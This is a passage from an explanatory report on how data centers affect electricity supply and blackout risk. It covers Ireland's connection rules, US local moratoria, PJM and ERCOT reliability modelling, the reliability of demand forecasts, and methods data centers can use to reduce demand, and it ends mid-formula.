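Ireland had a similar plan in 2021, when low winds and power plant repairs raised fears of winter blackouts. Mark Foley, chief executive of the grid operator EirGrid, told a parliamentary committee that data centers would turn on their generators in an emergency, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres will use generators in case of winter power emergency*. Backup generators could cover a shortage lasting an evening, but they would help little with one lasting years, because few have the fuel or permits to run that long. The case for refusal is therefore strongest in regions that expect to lack power plants or lines for a long time.

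### Ireland's halt on new connections in Dublin

Data centers used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 23% in 2025, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Households used 28% in 2025.

| Year | Data centers (GWh) | All other customers (GWh) | Data centers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | 23,360 | 5% |
| 2019 | 2,490 | 24,015 | 9% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 24,493 | 14% |
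| 2023 | 6,339 | 24,242 | 21% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 25,324 | 23% |

Over those ten years, data centers accounted for about 77% of the growth in the country's electricity use. Everyone else's use rose by only 8%.

Dublin has 97% of the sites, according to the law firm Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026). The city could take so many because the high-voltage lines Ireland built into it in the 1970s and 1980s had spare capacity, according to EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026). Data centers have since used most of that capacity.

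In *Potential impact of the Large Energy User Connection Policy*, Bonserio and Daly (2026), two energy researchers at University College Cork, date the halt on new Dublin connections to 2020. In November 2021, the national regulator tightened the rules by telling network companies to offer a data center a connection only if this was consistent with the electricity system's needs. The regulator said it did not favor a moratorium, but the law firm William Fry concluded in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* that the criteria were strict enough to amount to one.

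Ireland's data centers used 91% more electricity in 2025 than in 2021 despite the halt, because companies that already had connection contracts kept opening and filling their sites. Data centers with contracts total about 2,000 MW and will make up nearly a third of the country's demand if they all use their full allowance. Refusing new connections therefore takes years to have much effect. Ireland would have had to start well before 2020 to avoid its current strain, and a region that starts today will get little relief next summer.

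Demand forecasts rest largely on contracts that companies have signed. EirGrid, the grid operator, expects data centers to use 31% of Ireland's electricity by 2034, according to the regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities. That forecast may be too high. It put data centers' use in 2025 at 9.4 million megawatt-hours, but the Central Statistics Office (CSO) reported 7.7 million. The two bodies may be counting different sites, since the CSO identifies data centers partly by searching for company names.

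### What the new Irish policy requires

On December 12, 2025, the CRU replaced the halt with conditions that depend on a site's maximum import capacity, the most power it may draw from the grid. The CRU measures this capacity in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are roughly equal to megawatts.

| Maximum import capacity | Generation the data center must provide |
|---|---|
| Below 1 MVA | None, although the network company still considers the location |
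| 1 to under 10 MVA | Its own on-site plant, large enough to cover the full import capacity |
| 10 MVA or more | New generation or storage on site or electrically close, large enough to cover the full import capacity and selling into the wholesale market |

The regulator counts each plant at less than its rated output, to allow for breakdowns and other limits. If a gas plant counted at 90%, a 100 MW data center would need about 111 MW of gas capacity. The plant must be able to run whenever the grid needs it, so a diesel generator with a permit for a few hundred hours a year would not qualify. Large sites need this capacity in addition to any backup generation.

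Within six years of connecting, a data center of 1 MVA or more must also match at least 80% of its yearly electricity use with output from new renewable projects in Ireland. Projects that already receive state support do not count, a rule meant to make data centers pay for wind and solar farms that Ireland would not otherwise have had.

A large data center cannot start up until its generation is ready. If the generator later fails or withdraws and the owner has no immediate replacement, EirGrid can reduce the site's import capacity or disconnect it, according to EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy* (2026).

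In return, the data center is exempt from mandatory demand curtailment. During a supply emergency, the local network company, ESB Networks, can order customers on high-voltage lines to reduce their demand. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025), it cannot give that order to data centers that meet the generation requirement.

Unlike PJM's rejected plan, the Irish rule requires the new plant to be electrically close to the data center, so congested lines are less likely to block its power. But if the plant breaks down on a cold, windless evening, the data center will draw power from everyone else's supply, and the exemption will leave ESB Networks without its usual way of making the site cut back.

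### Why Dublin is still closed

The new policy formally ended the halt, but EirGrid said in May 2026 that the greater Dublin region was "fully constrained". The main reason is that the policy requires a new data center there to come with a new generator. When a power line fails, every nearby generator sends a surge of current into the fault, and circuit breakers have to interrupt it. Dublin already has so many generators that the surge can exceed what some breakers can handle, which endangers equipment and workers. EirGrid therefore cannot safely connect a new generator, or the data center that depends on it, until it has built more 400-kilovolt lines.

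EirGrid sees room for 50 to 100 MW of data centers in each of three other areas (Galway, Limerick and Cork), or 150 to 300 MW in all. Even there, it advises developers to assume that they cannot connect before the mid-2030s, because many of the substations already need years of work on repairs and other connections. Even 300 MW would cover about 5% of the roughly 5,800 MW that developers are interested in building, though EirGrid says there could be more room if they put wind or solar farms at the same point on the grid.

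EirGrid does not expect data centers that follow the new policy to worsen Ireland's shortage of generation, because each one brings its own generation. That is reasonable, but data centers can strain a grid in other ways. Some Irish sites have cut their demand abruptly when the voltage dipped, as sites in Virginia did in July 2026. The island's peak demand is only about 7,500 MW, so a sudden loss of demand as large as Virginia's would equal 40% of it. EirGrid will allow new sites only if the industry fixes this problem.

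Ireland still refuses most large data centers, but it now judges each application separately, on engineering grounds. EU law limits the reasons a network company can give for refusing a connection, and the CRU, Ireland's energy regulator, requires those reasons to be objective and justified. A developer can check such a refusal against data on the grid, which is harder with a general ban.

### Local pauses in the United States

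In the United States, FERC has declined to establish that PJM can turn large loads away, and Virginia's legislature has declined to give state regulators that power. Many refusals are therefore left to city councils and county boards, which control land use and building permits.

*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) describes four recent citywide pauses on new data centers. Electricity was a stated concern in three of them.

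| City | Decision | Concerns about electricity | Other concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boise, Idaho | Moratorium on "mega data centers", approved November 10, 2026 | "Unprecedented" demand | Water, land, noise, heat, emissions |
| Memphis, Tennessee | 135-day pause, passed 7–5 on October 20 | High demand, new substations, backup generators | Water, traffic, noise, vibration, air quality, emergency services |
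| Marshalltown, Iowa | Four-month pause, adopted in August | Demand and utility capacity | Water, noise, transportation, public safety |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | Existing pause extended 5–0 to June 30, 2027 | None reported | Land use |

In Boise, Mayor Lauren McLean proposed the moratorium four days before the council approved it. She said the largest data centers did not belong anywhere in Idaho and that, without a statewide moratorium, the city had to act alone. Boise had no applications for data centers that large, so the council did not have to weigh a specific project's size, taxes or power supply.

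Memphis's council split 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium, which failed, and then passed the shorter pause. It discussed permanent rules on November 9 but did not vote on any. That same day, Marshalltown's council debated its own rules for more than three hours and sent part of them back to its planning commission. Marshalltown council member Marco Yepez-Gomez had wanted a longer pause.

These councils combined objections that call for different remedies. A city can address noise with sound limits, address land use with zoning, and end a tax break it thinks too generous, although taxes were not among the concerns Greenwood reports from these four cities. It can do all of this without knowing whether the grid has enough power in August.

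Refusing a data center helps the neighbors if the local substation is overloaded, but it does much less if the whole region lacks power plants. Ireland's regulator can set terms for the whole country, while a US city can refuse only data centers inside its borders. One built just outside the city limits would draw on the same regional supply, and the city's households would face the same risk of rotating outages.

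Local refusals could help in northern Virginia, where congested power lines can make a shortage worse than in the rest of the region. Urbano (2026) reports in *Data Centers* that Prince William County, which is there, moved in September to end by-right development, which lets a company build without a county board vote if its project fits the zoning. Without it, the board could refuse a data center for any of the reasons above, including power supply.

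### How much the moratoria have stopped

By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that most of these measures were temporary, meant to give officials time to write standards. New York had a statewide moratorium, but governors and legislators elsewhere were hesitant to follow. Permanent bans were rarer. Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first in mid-September, and Urbano counted eight new moratoria elsewhere that week.

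The number of local moratoria on data centers had passed 300 by October 18, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The article reports a project-by-project count by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data center industries. Developers were planning about 21,000 MW of data centers in areas with moratoria, but SemiAnalysis expected delays to only three projects, totaling about 2,300 MW, or 11% of the planned capacity. It expected 38,000 MW of data centers to open nationwide in 2027.

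SemiAnalysis found that a moratorium often doesn't cover the project's site, starts after the developer has its permit, or ends before the developer needs one. Marshalltown's four-month pause, for example, would barely affect a project that takes years to build. The count also leaves out a pause in Texas involving the state's environmental agency, which could affect far more projects than a city's rule.

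The figures are good evidence that local moratoria have done little to reduce the demand expected in the next year or two. They are weaker evidence about later years, because the count covers only projects that developers have already planned. It misses any company that avoids Boise because of its moratorium. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that governments increasingly adopt restrictions before anyone has proposed a data center, so this uncounted deterrent effect may grow.

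### Lost investment and demand that moves elsewhere

A place that refuses a data center gives up tax revenue, construction work and some permanent jobs. In Ireland, the industry says slow grid connections "deter data centre developers from investing here", according to The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026). EirGrid credits data centers with a significant part in the country's economic growth over the past decade.

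Refusing a data center costs the host town property tax revenue, but everyone on the same part of the grid shares the risk of outages. A town may therefore accept a data center that its region would be better off without. It may also refuse one, lose the revenue, and still face a shortage caused by a data center in the next county.

A speaker at an Irish industry conference instead blamed complacency for the squeeze (The Irish Times, *Complacency led to energy squeeze in Republic, conference told*, 2026). If Ireland had built enough plants and lines, it would have less reason to refuse anyone. EirGrid's history supports part of this argument, since Ireland signed up 2,000 MW of data centers without significant additions to its network, relying on lines from decades earlier. But that history also supports the case for refusing new data centers, because it shows that approving demand before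 building the lines can contribute to a shortage.

Refusal can also move demand instead of preventing it. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, found that US bans are mostly in metropolitan areas, while more of the new data centers are going to rural ones. If a developer moves from a city to a rural county on the same grid, the region needs just as much generation and may need longer power lines. If the developer moves to another grid, the first region avoids the added demand and the second has to meet it.

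The location of a new data center determines whether it ends up on a dirtier or weaker grid, as opponents of refusal often warn it will. Ireland's grid has no ordinary alternating-current link to the rest of Europe, and EirGrid says this makes it harder to run than the networks serving London or Paris, which belong to much larger systems. A data center that Ireland turned away could easily end up on a stronger grid. Its emissions might rise or fall, depending on whether coal, gas, nuclear or renewable plants met the extra demand.

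### Whether on-site gas plants remove the conflict

A data center with its own power plant adds as much supply as demand, which seems to answer the case for refusing it. In Ireland, though, the plant would probably burn gas at first, because Irish policy allows six years before renewables must cover 80% of the data center's use. After that, the other 20% can still come from gas or diesel turbines, the national broadcaster RTÉ reported.

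Bonserio and Daly calculated the effects of building all 5,800 MW between 2026 and 2040. They assumed that each site would run entirely on fossil fuels for six years and then on 80% renewable power, and that gas plants would emit 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a data center that used a steady 80 MW would cause about 280,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year for the first six years, and about 56,000 a year after that.

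In this scenario, Ireland's power plants burn twice as much gas in 2030 as in official projections, and five times as much in 2040. Renewables supply 77% of the country's electricity in 2040 instead of 90%, even though the data centers have paid for a lot of new wind and solar power. The new plants mostly serve the new demand, so they don't replace the fossil fuels Ireland already burns.

The scenario is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. EirGrid has room for at most about 300 MW under the new policy, probably not before the mid-2030s, so gas use is very unlikely to double by 2030. The calculation is more useful for estimating what would happen if Ireland built enough power lines to connect everyone who wants a connection.

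The policy has already shifted the focus of the Irish dispute from electricity supply to fuel. Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and ClientEarth sued the regulator, the CRU, in March 2026. They argue that its rules breach climate law and would tie the country to expensive gas for years, according to ClientEarth's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026). The High Court began hearing the case in November. The CRU denied breaching the law and said its main role was to keep the electricity supply secure, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026).

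Gas plants can also fail in the weather that causes shortages, as they did in Texas in 2021. Ireland imports most of its gas, and a cold spell raises demand for both heating and electricity. On-site gas is more dependable in a heat wave, although a data center would need some extra capacity because turbines produce less power in hot weather.

The Irish government opposes data centers that have no grid connection and run mainly on their own fossil fuel plants. Such a site would take no power from households, but it would compete with them for gas, and its plant could not supply the grid in an emergency. Requiring the plant to connect and sell its power lets the grid use whatever the data center does not need.

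For people living nearby, the bigger change may be air pollution. Backup diesel generators usually run only for tests and a few emergencies a year. A plant that meets the Irish rule must be able to run at any time, so neighbors could be breathing the exhaust of a working power station. Memphis's draft law listed backup generators and air quality among its reasons for a pause, so a developer's offer to build a gas plant there would add to concerns about pollution even as it eased those about electricity.

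## How much data centers raise the risk of blackouts

People who want to cut off or refuse data centers usually blame them for power shortages. Supporters of equal service blame slow construction of power plants and lines. Grid operators explaining a bad day tend to blame the weather and plant breakdowns. PJM had all of these problems at once on July 2, 2026, so no one can settle the argument from that day alone. Planners simulate a grid many times under different conditions and count the days when supply runs out.

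### Loss-of-load expectation

The loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) is the expected number of days a year on which supply falls short of demand. If p₁ is the probability of a shortfall on the first day of the year, p₂ on the second, and so on, then

LOLE = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₃₆₅

The usual target of 0.1 allows one such day in ten years. To estimate the probabilities, PJM simulates supply and demand hour by hour. It uses 31 years of weather, going back to 1993 (Graf 2025, *Resource Adequacy Risk Modeling and Capacity Accreditation in PJM*). It shifts each year's weather by up to six days in either direction, so a heat wave that fell on a weekend can fall on a workday. If PJM uses every shift, it gets 403 versions of a year's demand.

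Models have to simulate the hours in order because a battery that runs down at 7 p.m. can't supply power at 9 p.m. E3 (2025), a consulting firm that reviewed PJM's model, reports a broad and growing consensus among planners for this approach.

A hypothetical grid shows why constant demand matters so much. It has five very hot days a year, 20 warm ones and 340 mild ones. Power plants sometimes fail, so on any day supply has a 2% chance of being below 100 GW and a 10% chance of being below 105 GW, though it never falls below 95 GW. Data centers then add 5 GW of demand in every hour of the year.

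| Type of day | Peak before | Expected shortfall days before | Peak after | Expected shortfall days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hot (5 days) | 100 GW | 5 × 2% = 0.10 | 105 GW | 5 × 10% = 0.50 |
| Warm (20 days) | 95 GW | 0 | 100 GW | 20 × 2% = 0.40 |
| Mild (340 days) | 80 GW | 0 | 85 GW | 0 |
| LOLE | | 0.10 | | 0.90 |

Peak demand rises by 5%, but the risk of blackouts rises ninefold because the hottest days become more dangerous and warm days that used to be safe become risky.

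The example also shows how people can agree on the facts but disagree about the cause. LOLE would be 0.10 without the data centers, 0.10 if developers had built another 5 GW of perfectly reliable supply, and 0.50 if the five very hot days had been only warm. Removing any one cause removes much of the same risk, so there is no single correct way to divide the blame. For policy, it matters more which cause someone can change in time. Nobody can control the weather, and a large power plant takes years to build, but a utility can delay a data center's connection or arrange for it to use less power on a few days.

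Real power plants are also more likely to fail together than the example assumes, as Graf emphasizes. Extreme weather can raise demand and disable several plants on the same day.

LOLE doesn't measure how large a shortfall is or how long it lasts, so a day when the grid is slightly short for an hour counts the same as a day when it is badly short for many hours. If PJM were 1,000 MW short when customers wanted 150,000 MW, the shortfall would be 0.7% of demand, and most homes would keep their power. An LOLE of 13 therefore doesn't mean that each household should expect 13 outages a year.

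### Forecasts of demand

PJM forecast in 2025 that its summer peak would grow by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, with data centers accounting for about 30 GW of the increase. In mid-October 2026, its grid served about 11 GW of data center demand, including sites that opened before 2024, so data centers would have to add at least 19 GW more in about four years for the forecast to come true.

In January 2026, PJM slightly lowered its forecast of electricity demand for the next few years, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026). PJM still expected large growth over two decades.

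The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's main power grids, published its latest ten-year assessment the same month. It projected that summer peak demand would grow by 224 GW and winter peak demand by 246 GW, with new data centers causing most of the summer increase, Utility Dive reported. It listed PJM, Texas, the Midwest's operator MISO and parts of the Pacific Northwest as high-risk areas. In March, Robb (2026) told Congress on NERC's behalf that 13 of NERC's 23 assessment areas could struggle to secure enough supply over the decade.

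A year earlier, NERC had expected summer demand to grow by 132 GW. The newer figure uses projections the industry compiled in mid-2025, according to POWER Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*. The estimate rose by 69% in one year, so it could also fall quickly.

NERC attributes the risk to supply problems as well as demand. In a summary of its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, it lists equipment shortages, slow grid connections and slow approvals as threats to new supply. It also warns about the changing mix of power plants, as owners close coal plants and developers build solar farms and batteries. Kearney and McLaughlin focus on this change and winter demand in their account of the same assessment, *U.S. faces growing risks of power outages due to rising winter demand*.

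The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that data centers worldwide will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours. Data centers' use already grew by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

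But you can't tell from a world total whether Virginia will have enough power at 8 p.m. in July. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecast that US electricity use would rise by nearly 2% in 2026 because of air conditioning and industry as well as data centers.

### Why a good seasonal outlook isn't a guarantee

Larson (2026) reports in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* that NERC found no region at high risk for summer 2026. Analysts in the article called this a reprieve and expected data center demand to bring the risk back by 2030. In its summer readiness slides, PJM (2026) found "no reliability concerns" in a study of a 169,128 MW peak, a level it thought demand had about a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

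PJM estimates that demand on July 2 would have stayed below that level even without demand response. But plant failures and congested lines still brought PJM close to ordering data centers to switch to their own generators.

PJM's metered peak that day was also lower than its 2006 record, so higher demand alone cannot explain the emergency. Data centers still made it worse, because PJM would have needed less power that evening without them.

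Weather and fuel are the main concerns for the coming winter. NERC reported in November that supplies had improved, but that overloaded power lines and gas pipelines could cause shortages in parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).

### The Pennsylvania study

*Assessing Electricity Resource Adequacy in Pennsylvania and PJM*, released by the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission in September 2026, is the most direct attempt to isolate the effect of data centers on the risk of blackouts. A team led by the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics first modeled which power plants owners would build and close through 2040 under different levels of demand. It then simulated how reliably the resulting grid would serve customers through 2030.

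| Scenario | Assumptions | PJM's LOLE in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No New Data Centers | No new data centers after 2026 | Below 0.1 |
| Reference | PJM's 2026 demand forecast, no further policy changes, gradually improving supply | 0.59 |
| High Load and Low Supply | More data center demand than PJM forecasts, with tight supply through 2040 | 13.20 |

PJM misses its target in every year from 2027 through 2030 in both scenarios with new data centers. Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said the reference result meant "running the grid at the red line", according to The Express' *Study warns of electricity shortages unless supply keeps pace* (2026). In that result, PJM would have about six shortfall days in ten years if conditions stayed as they were in 2030. The newspaper described this less precisely as six shortfalls per decade.

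The comparison between the first two scenarios is good evidence that new data centers would push PJM past its target, and Synapse attributes the reference result mainly to them. However, none of the three scenarios combines PJM's demand forecast with much faster construction, so the study can't show whether building more plants would work as well as refusing data centers, which supporters of equal service would want to know.

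The worst case drew the headlines because 13.2 days is 132 times the target. It changes both demand and supply, so we can't tell from it how much of the increase comes from data centers alone. It also makes the extreme assumption that data centers add more than 200 TWh of yearly use across PJM between 2029 and 2030. All of Pennsylvania used roughly 150 TWh in 2025. The added use equals about 23 GW of constant demand, or twice the data center demand on PJM's grid in October 2026. It is also about 40% of the growth the IEA expects from data centers worldwide between 2025 and 2030.

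In the same scenario, power plants fail to supply between 2% and 19% of the electricity PJM needs from 2031 to 2040. Long before that happened, developers would probably stop opening data centers they couldn't reliably power. The worst case is a useful warning about approving data centers without enough electricity to run them, but a poor prediction of how many blackouts Pennsylvanians will have.

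### Requests that may never become demand

Most of the uncertainty comes from data centers that are planned but not yet built. Suppose a company wants to build one 300 MW data center and asks three utilities for a connection while it chooses a site. If each utility includes the full request in its forecast, the three forecasts together include 900 MW for that data center. If each counts a third of the request, the total is correct, but none of the utilities knows where the demand will appear.

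Other requests are speculative, because a developer may want a place in the queue before it has a tenant, financing or even land. Utilities have some reason to accept optimistic forecasts, since they can earn a return on the lines and substations they build.

Pennsylvania is trying to make these errors easier to find. A 2025 law gave the state's utility commission oversight of utilities' demand forecasts, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Electricity Load Forecast Accountability Annual Report* (2026). DeFrank (2026), the commission's chairman, told state senators about a proposed public list of data center applications with their location, size and progress. The list would help outsiders spot duplicate applications within Pennsylvania, but not duplicates filed in other states, such as Ohio or Texas.

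PJM hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to make an independent forecast through 2047. Stover and Patria (2026) describe how the firm counts individual projects, makes a separate estimate from the wider market and its constraints, and then reconciles the two. The second step is a useful check on the project count, which can grow as long as developers keep filing applications, even if there aren't enough chips and electrical equipment to fill the buildings.

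In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects such bottlenecks to make very fast growth less likely in the next few years but leave room for more growth after 2030. Equipment shortages don't necessarily reduce the risk of blackouts, because they can also delay power plants.

Pennsylvania's electricity use was roughly flat in 2025 even as forecasts climbed, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *PUC Power Outlook Highlights Changing Electricity Demand* (2026). This is another reason for caution, but it is weak evidence about PJM as a whole, because PJM's largest cluster of data centers is in Virginia.

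### How far the forecasts could be wrong

Sean O'Leary of the Ohio River Valley Institute, an advocacy group, thinks the Pennsylvania study overstates the risk because it uses PJM's forecast. In *The Risk of Overreaction to Grid Reliability Concerns in Pennsylvania* (2026), he cites the energy research firm Enverus, which expects about half as much growth in peak demand as PJM does. PJM expects its peak to rise from below 160,000 MW to more than 250,000 MW by 2046. The two forecasts differ most over the next five years, the period the Pennsylvania study tested for reliability.

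O'Leary also quotes PJM's forecast of 5.3% growth a year for ten years. At that rate, a 160,000 MW peak would reach about 268,000 MW by 2036. PJM expects a much lower peak even after that date, so the 5.3% must refer to total energy use. Data centers raise energy use faster than peak demand because they run all night and through mild weather. People who confuse the two rates will overestimate how many power plants PJM needs for the hour of highest demand.

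His argument that a 20% reserve margin already protects PJM is less convincing. PJM needs that margin to cover plant breakdowns and extreme weather, and its last two capacity auctions didn't secure enough capacity to meet it. If the margin also has to cover forecasting mistakes, less of it is left for a day like July 2.

Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) argue in *Review of NERC’s 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* that NERC undercounts power plants that are likely to connect and imports from neighboring regions, and that its demand forecasts may be too high. In slides accompanying the review, their firm, Grid Strategies, calculates that every region could meet its summer peak and reserve needs in 2030 if all the firm's corrections are right and data centers need much less power than expected.

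That requires many things to go well at once. Imports are the least certain of them, because one heat wave can cover several regions and lead a grid operator to cut its exports, as PJM did in early July. Brooks and colleagues argue more persuasively that NERC overstates the risk than that the risk is small.

### PJM's shrinking target

The target for PJM's backstop purchase is the clearest sign of forecasting trouble. PJM based it on the shortfall of about 6,800 MW in its July auction, which secured 138,318 MW (PJM, 2026).

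Howland reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the target could drop to 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts. That would be a cut of about 6,200 MW, or 91%, without any new power plants. The cut is less than 4% of PJM's summer peak. When a grid is close to its limit, a small error in forecasting demand can create or remove almost the entire shortfall.

The 630 MW figure is an estimate for a target that PJM hasn't set yet. In an amended filing on October 29, PJM (2026) said it would recalculate the shortfall with updated information and aimed to begin the purchase on March 1, 2027. It still blamed the last two shortfalls on large loads growing faster than supply. Utilities may now have a reason to forecast less growth, because PJM wants to charge the large loads behind the shortage for the purchase. A lower forecast could spare a utility's area some of that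 cost.

If the lower forecasts prove correct, the Pennsylvania study's reference result is probably too high, because Synapse used PJM's January forecast. The correction could be large, since a 5% change in peak demand changed the risk ninefold in the small example above. That ratio doesn't apply directly to PJM, which has different weather and power plants.

Buying either too much capacity or too little would do harm. O'Leary compares a gas plant in Ohio that cost $907 per kilowatt in 2023 with one that developers have just announced in Pennsylvania, at $3,467 per kilowatt. At the newer price, 6,200 MW of unnecessary gas plants would cost about $21 billion. If PJM instead buys too little and the data centers open on schedule, households may lose power during a hot week.

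PJM's low supply of new plants is a problem whichever forecast proves right. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research said the July auction showed that the current system fails to bring in new capacity or demand response. She warned of an "intervention doom loop" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). If repeated rule changes make investors reluctant to build, officials will face another shortage and have a reason to change the rules again.

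### Texas met higher demand with new supply

Texas is the best evidence for the view that slow construction is the real problem. Demand on ERCOT's grid passed 91 GW in July 2026, more than 5 GW above its previous record, yet wholesale prices stayed low. Prices in Texas can rise to thousands of dollars per megawatt-hour when reserves are short, so low prices during record demand are a good sign that ERCOT had power to spare.

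Developers added large amounts of solar and battery capacity after ERCOT's emergency in September 2023. Texas generally lets a new generator connect before utilities have finished every upgrade needed to carry its full output, then limits its output when transmission lines reach capacity. PJM has traditionally required more of those upgrades before a generator connects.

PJM, by contrast, had an emergency when its metered peak demand was below its 2006 record. The comparison supports Hoos's complaint and weakens the claim that rising demand must cause blackouts.

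But PJM can't simply copy Texas. The sunshine and open land of West Texas make solar farms cheap to build, and PJM needs more of its capacity for winter mornings and long summer evenings. PJM also gives four-hour batteries little credit toward its capacity requirement. Texas had only one summer at this level of demand, and a run of plant failures could have made the results very different.

Most of Texas's data center boom is still to come. The consultancy Ascend Analytics estimates that more than 80% of the new large loads seeking a connection in the state won't have matching generation online by 2030, and expects this to limit growth in peak demand (Wilden 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*). Utilities can delay data center projects until there is enough supply, but if they connect them sooner, the risk of outages on the ERCOT grid will rise.

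### Why the risk moved to the evening

Because of solar power, Texas is now most likely to run short of electricity at 9 p.m., four hours after demand peaks. Suppose demand is 91 GW at 5 p.m. and solar farms supply 28 GW. Wind farms, batteries and other plants then have to provide 63 GW. By 9 p.m., demand has fallen to 82 GW, but solar output is zero, so the other sources have to provide all 82 GW.

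ERCOT's emergency in September 2023 came in the early evening, and PJM's net load on July 2 also peaked later than its total demand.

Data centers add as much demand after sunset as before it. If they drew another 5 GW in this example, the other sources would have to supply 87 GW at 9 p.m. Building more solar farms would help at 5 p.m. but wouldn't directly reduce the amount those sources must supply at 9 p.m.

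Batteries can cover that gap by charging at midday and discharging after sunset, but only until their stored energy runs out. A fleet that can deliver 10 GW for two hours holds 20 gigawatt-hours, enough to cover a 5 GW shortfall for four hours. That might be enough for a July evening, but an eight-hour shortfall of the same size would drain the batteries halfway through.

That makes the Texas record less reassuring about winter. Heating demand can peak before sunrise, when solar farms produce nothing and batteries may already have run down overnight. Clouds or snow can keep the batteries from recharging fully the next day. Batteries sized for a summer evening would run out early in an emergency as long as the one in February 2021.

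## Whether data centers can cut their demand safely

A data center can take less power from the grid by computing less, cooling its servers less, or switching to its own batteries and generators. Some of these methods work in seconds but last far less than the seven hours for which PJM needed some customers to cut demand on July 2, 2026. A cut can also happen too fast, as it did on July 22, when data centers in Virginia dropped nearly 4,000 MW of demand in about a minute and a half.

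### Ways to use less power

| Method | Typical speed | How long it can last | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing training or batch jobs | Seconds to minutes | Hours, until the work is due | Late results and idle chips |
| Slowing the chips | Seconds | Hours | Slower work |
| Answering requests with smaller AI models | About 10 seconds in a simulation | Hours | Some answers may be worse |
| Moving requests to another site | Seconds to minutes | As long as the other site has room | Spare computers elsewhere |
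| Cooling less | Minutes | Minutes, or a few hours with stored cold water | Extra cooling afterward |
| Batteries | Almost instant | Usually minutes | Wear, and less protection if the grid fails |
| Generators | Seconds to minutes | Days, if fuel and permits allow | Fuel, exhaust and breakdowns |

*Characterisation and Quantification of Data Centre Flexibility for Power System Support* (Takci, Day and Qadrdan, 2025) simulated a small data center whose servers use up to 1,000 kW. The data center reduced its demand mainly by delaying batch jobs, which are tasks that no user is waiting for, such as backups and data analysis. Its cooling then used less power too, because the servers gave off less heat. With no work to do, the servers still used 167 kW.

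The jobs in this model can wait between half an hour and three hours. If a site like this had started delaying jobs at 1:30 p.m. on July 2, it would have had to run the first of them by 4:30 p.m., more than an hour before PJM's demand peaked. To keep its demand down through an evening like that, a site needs jobs that can wait until night.

Slowing a chip cuts its power use by a larger percentage than it cuts its work. A chip's active power is roughly proportional to V²f, where V is its voltage and f its clock speed. Lowering both by 10% reduces active power to about 73% (0.9³) of its original level, while the chip does about 90% as much work. Real savings are smaller because a chip needs a minimum voltage and uses some power even when idle.

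### Training and answering users

A company training an AI model may run one job on thousands of chips for weeks. It saves its progress regularly, so it can stop the job and resume later from the last save. If a 30-day training run stops for seven hours on each of five days, it finishes about a day and a half late. The delay is expensive when the chips cost a lot, but it does not interrupt a service anyone is using.

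Users' questions can't wait like that. The company can send them to a data center in another region if that site has spare computers and the heat wave hasn't left both grids short. Otherwise it has to answer them on site with less electricity or use backup power.

### The Phoenix trial

In 2025, Emerald AI, whose software adjusts computing to suit grid conditions, tested this kind of control on a cluster of 256 AI chips in a commercial data center in Phoenix. The cluster ran a mix of jobs meant to represent normal use, and the software slowed or paused jobs according to how much delay each could tolerate. The cluster's power use fell by 25% for three hours during peak demand on the local grid, and the company reported that the jobs still met their performance targets.

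This result was measured on working equipment, so it is better evidence than a simulation. But a cluster that size uses a few hundred kilowatts at most, and a large data center uses hundreds of times as much. The result also depends on the mix of jobs, and three hours is less than half the length of the longest reductions on July 2.

Companies have since promised much larger reductions. Google reported in March 2026 that it had contracted 1 GW of data center demand response with US utilities (Patel, Chen and colleagues, *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing*, 2026). The contracts show that Google is willing to offer flexibility on a large scale, but confirming how much it delivers requires meter readings from a hot week.

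### Sending questions to smaller models

Patel and colleagues studied how data centers can save power without making users wait. Many requests don't need a company's largest AI model, so the data center can send some of them to a smaller one that uses less electricity. It can also pack requests onto fewer chips. A chip's power use jumps when it starts working and then rises more slowly as it takes on more requests, so a few busy chips use less power than many lightly loaded ones.

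The small models need spare capacity for this to work. Suppose R requests arrive each second. A share s must go to the small models, a share x can go to either size, and the operator sends a fraction f of those flexible requests to the small models. Then

requests to small models per second = R × (s + x × f)

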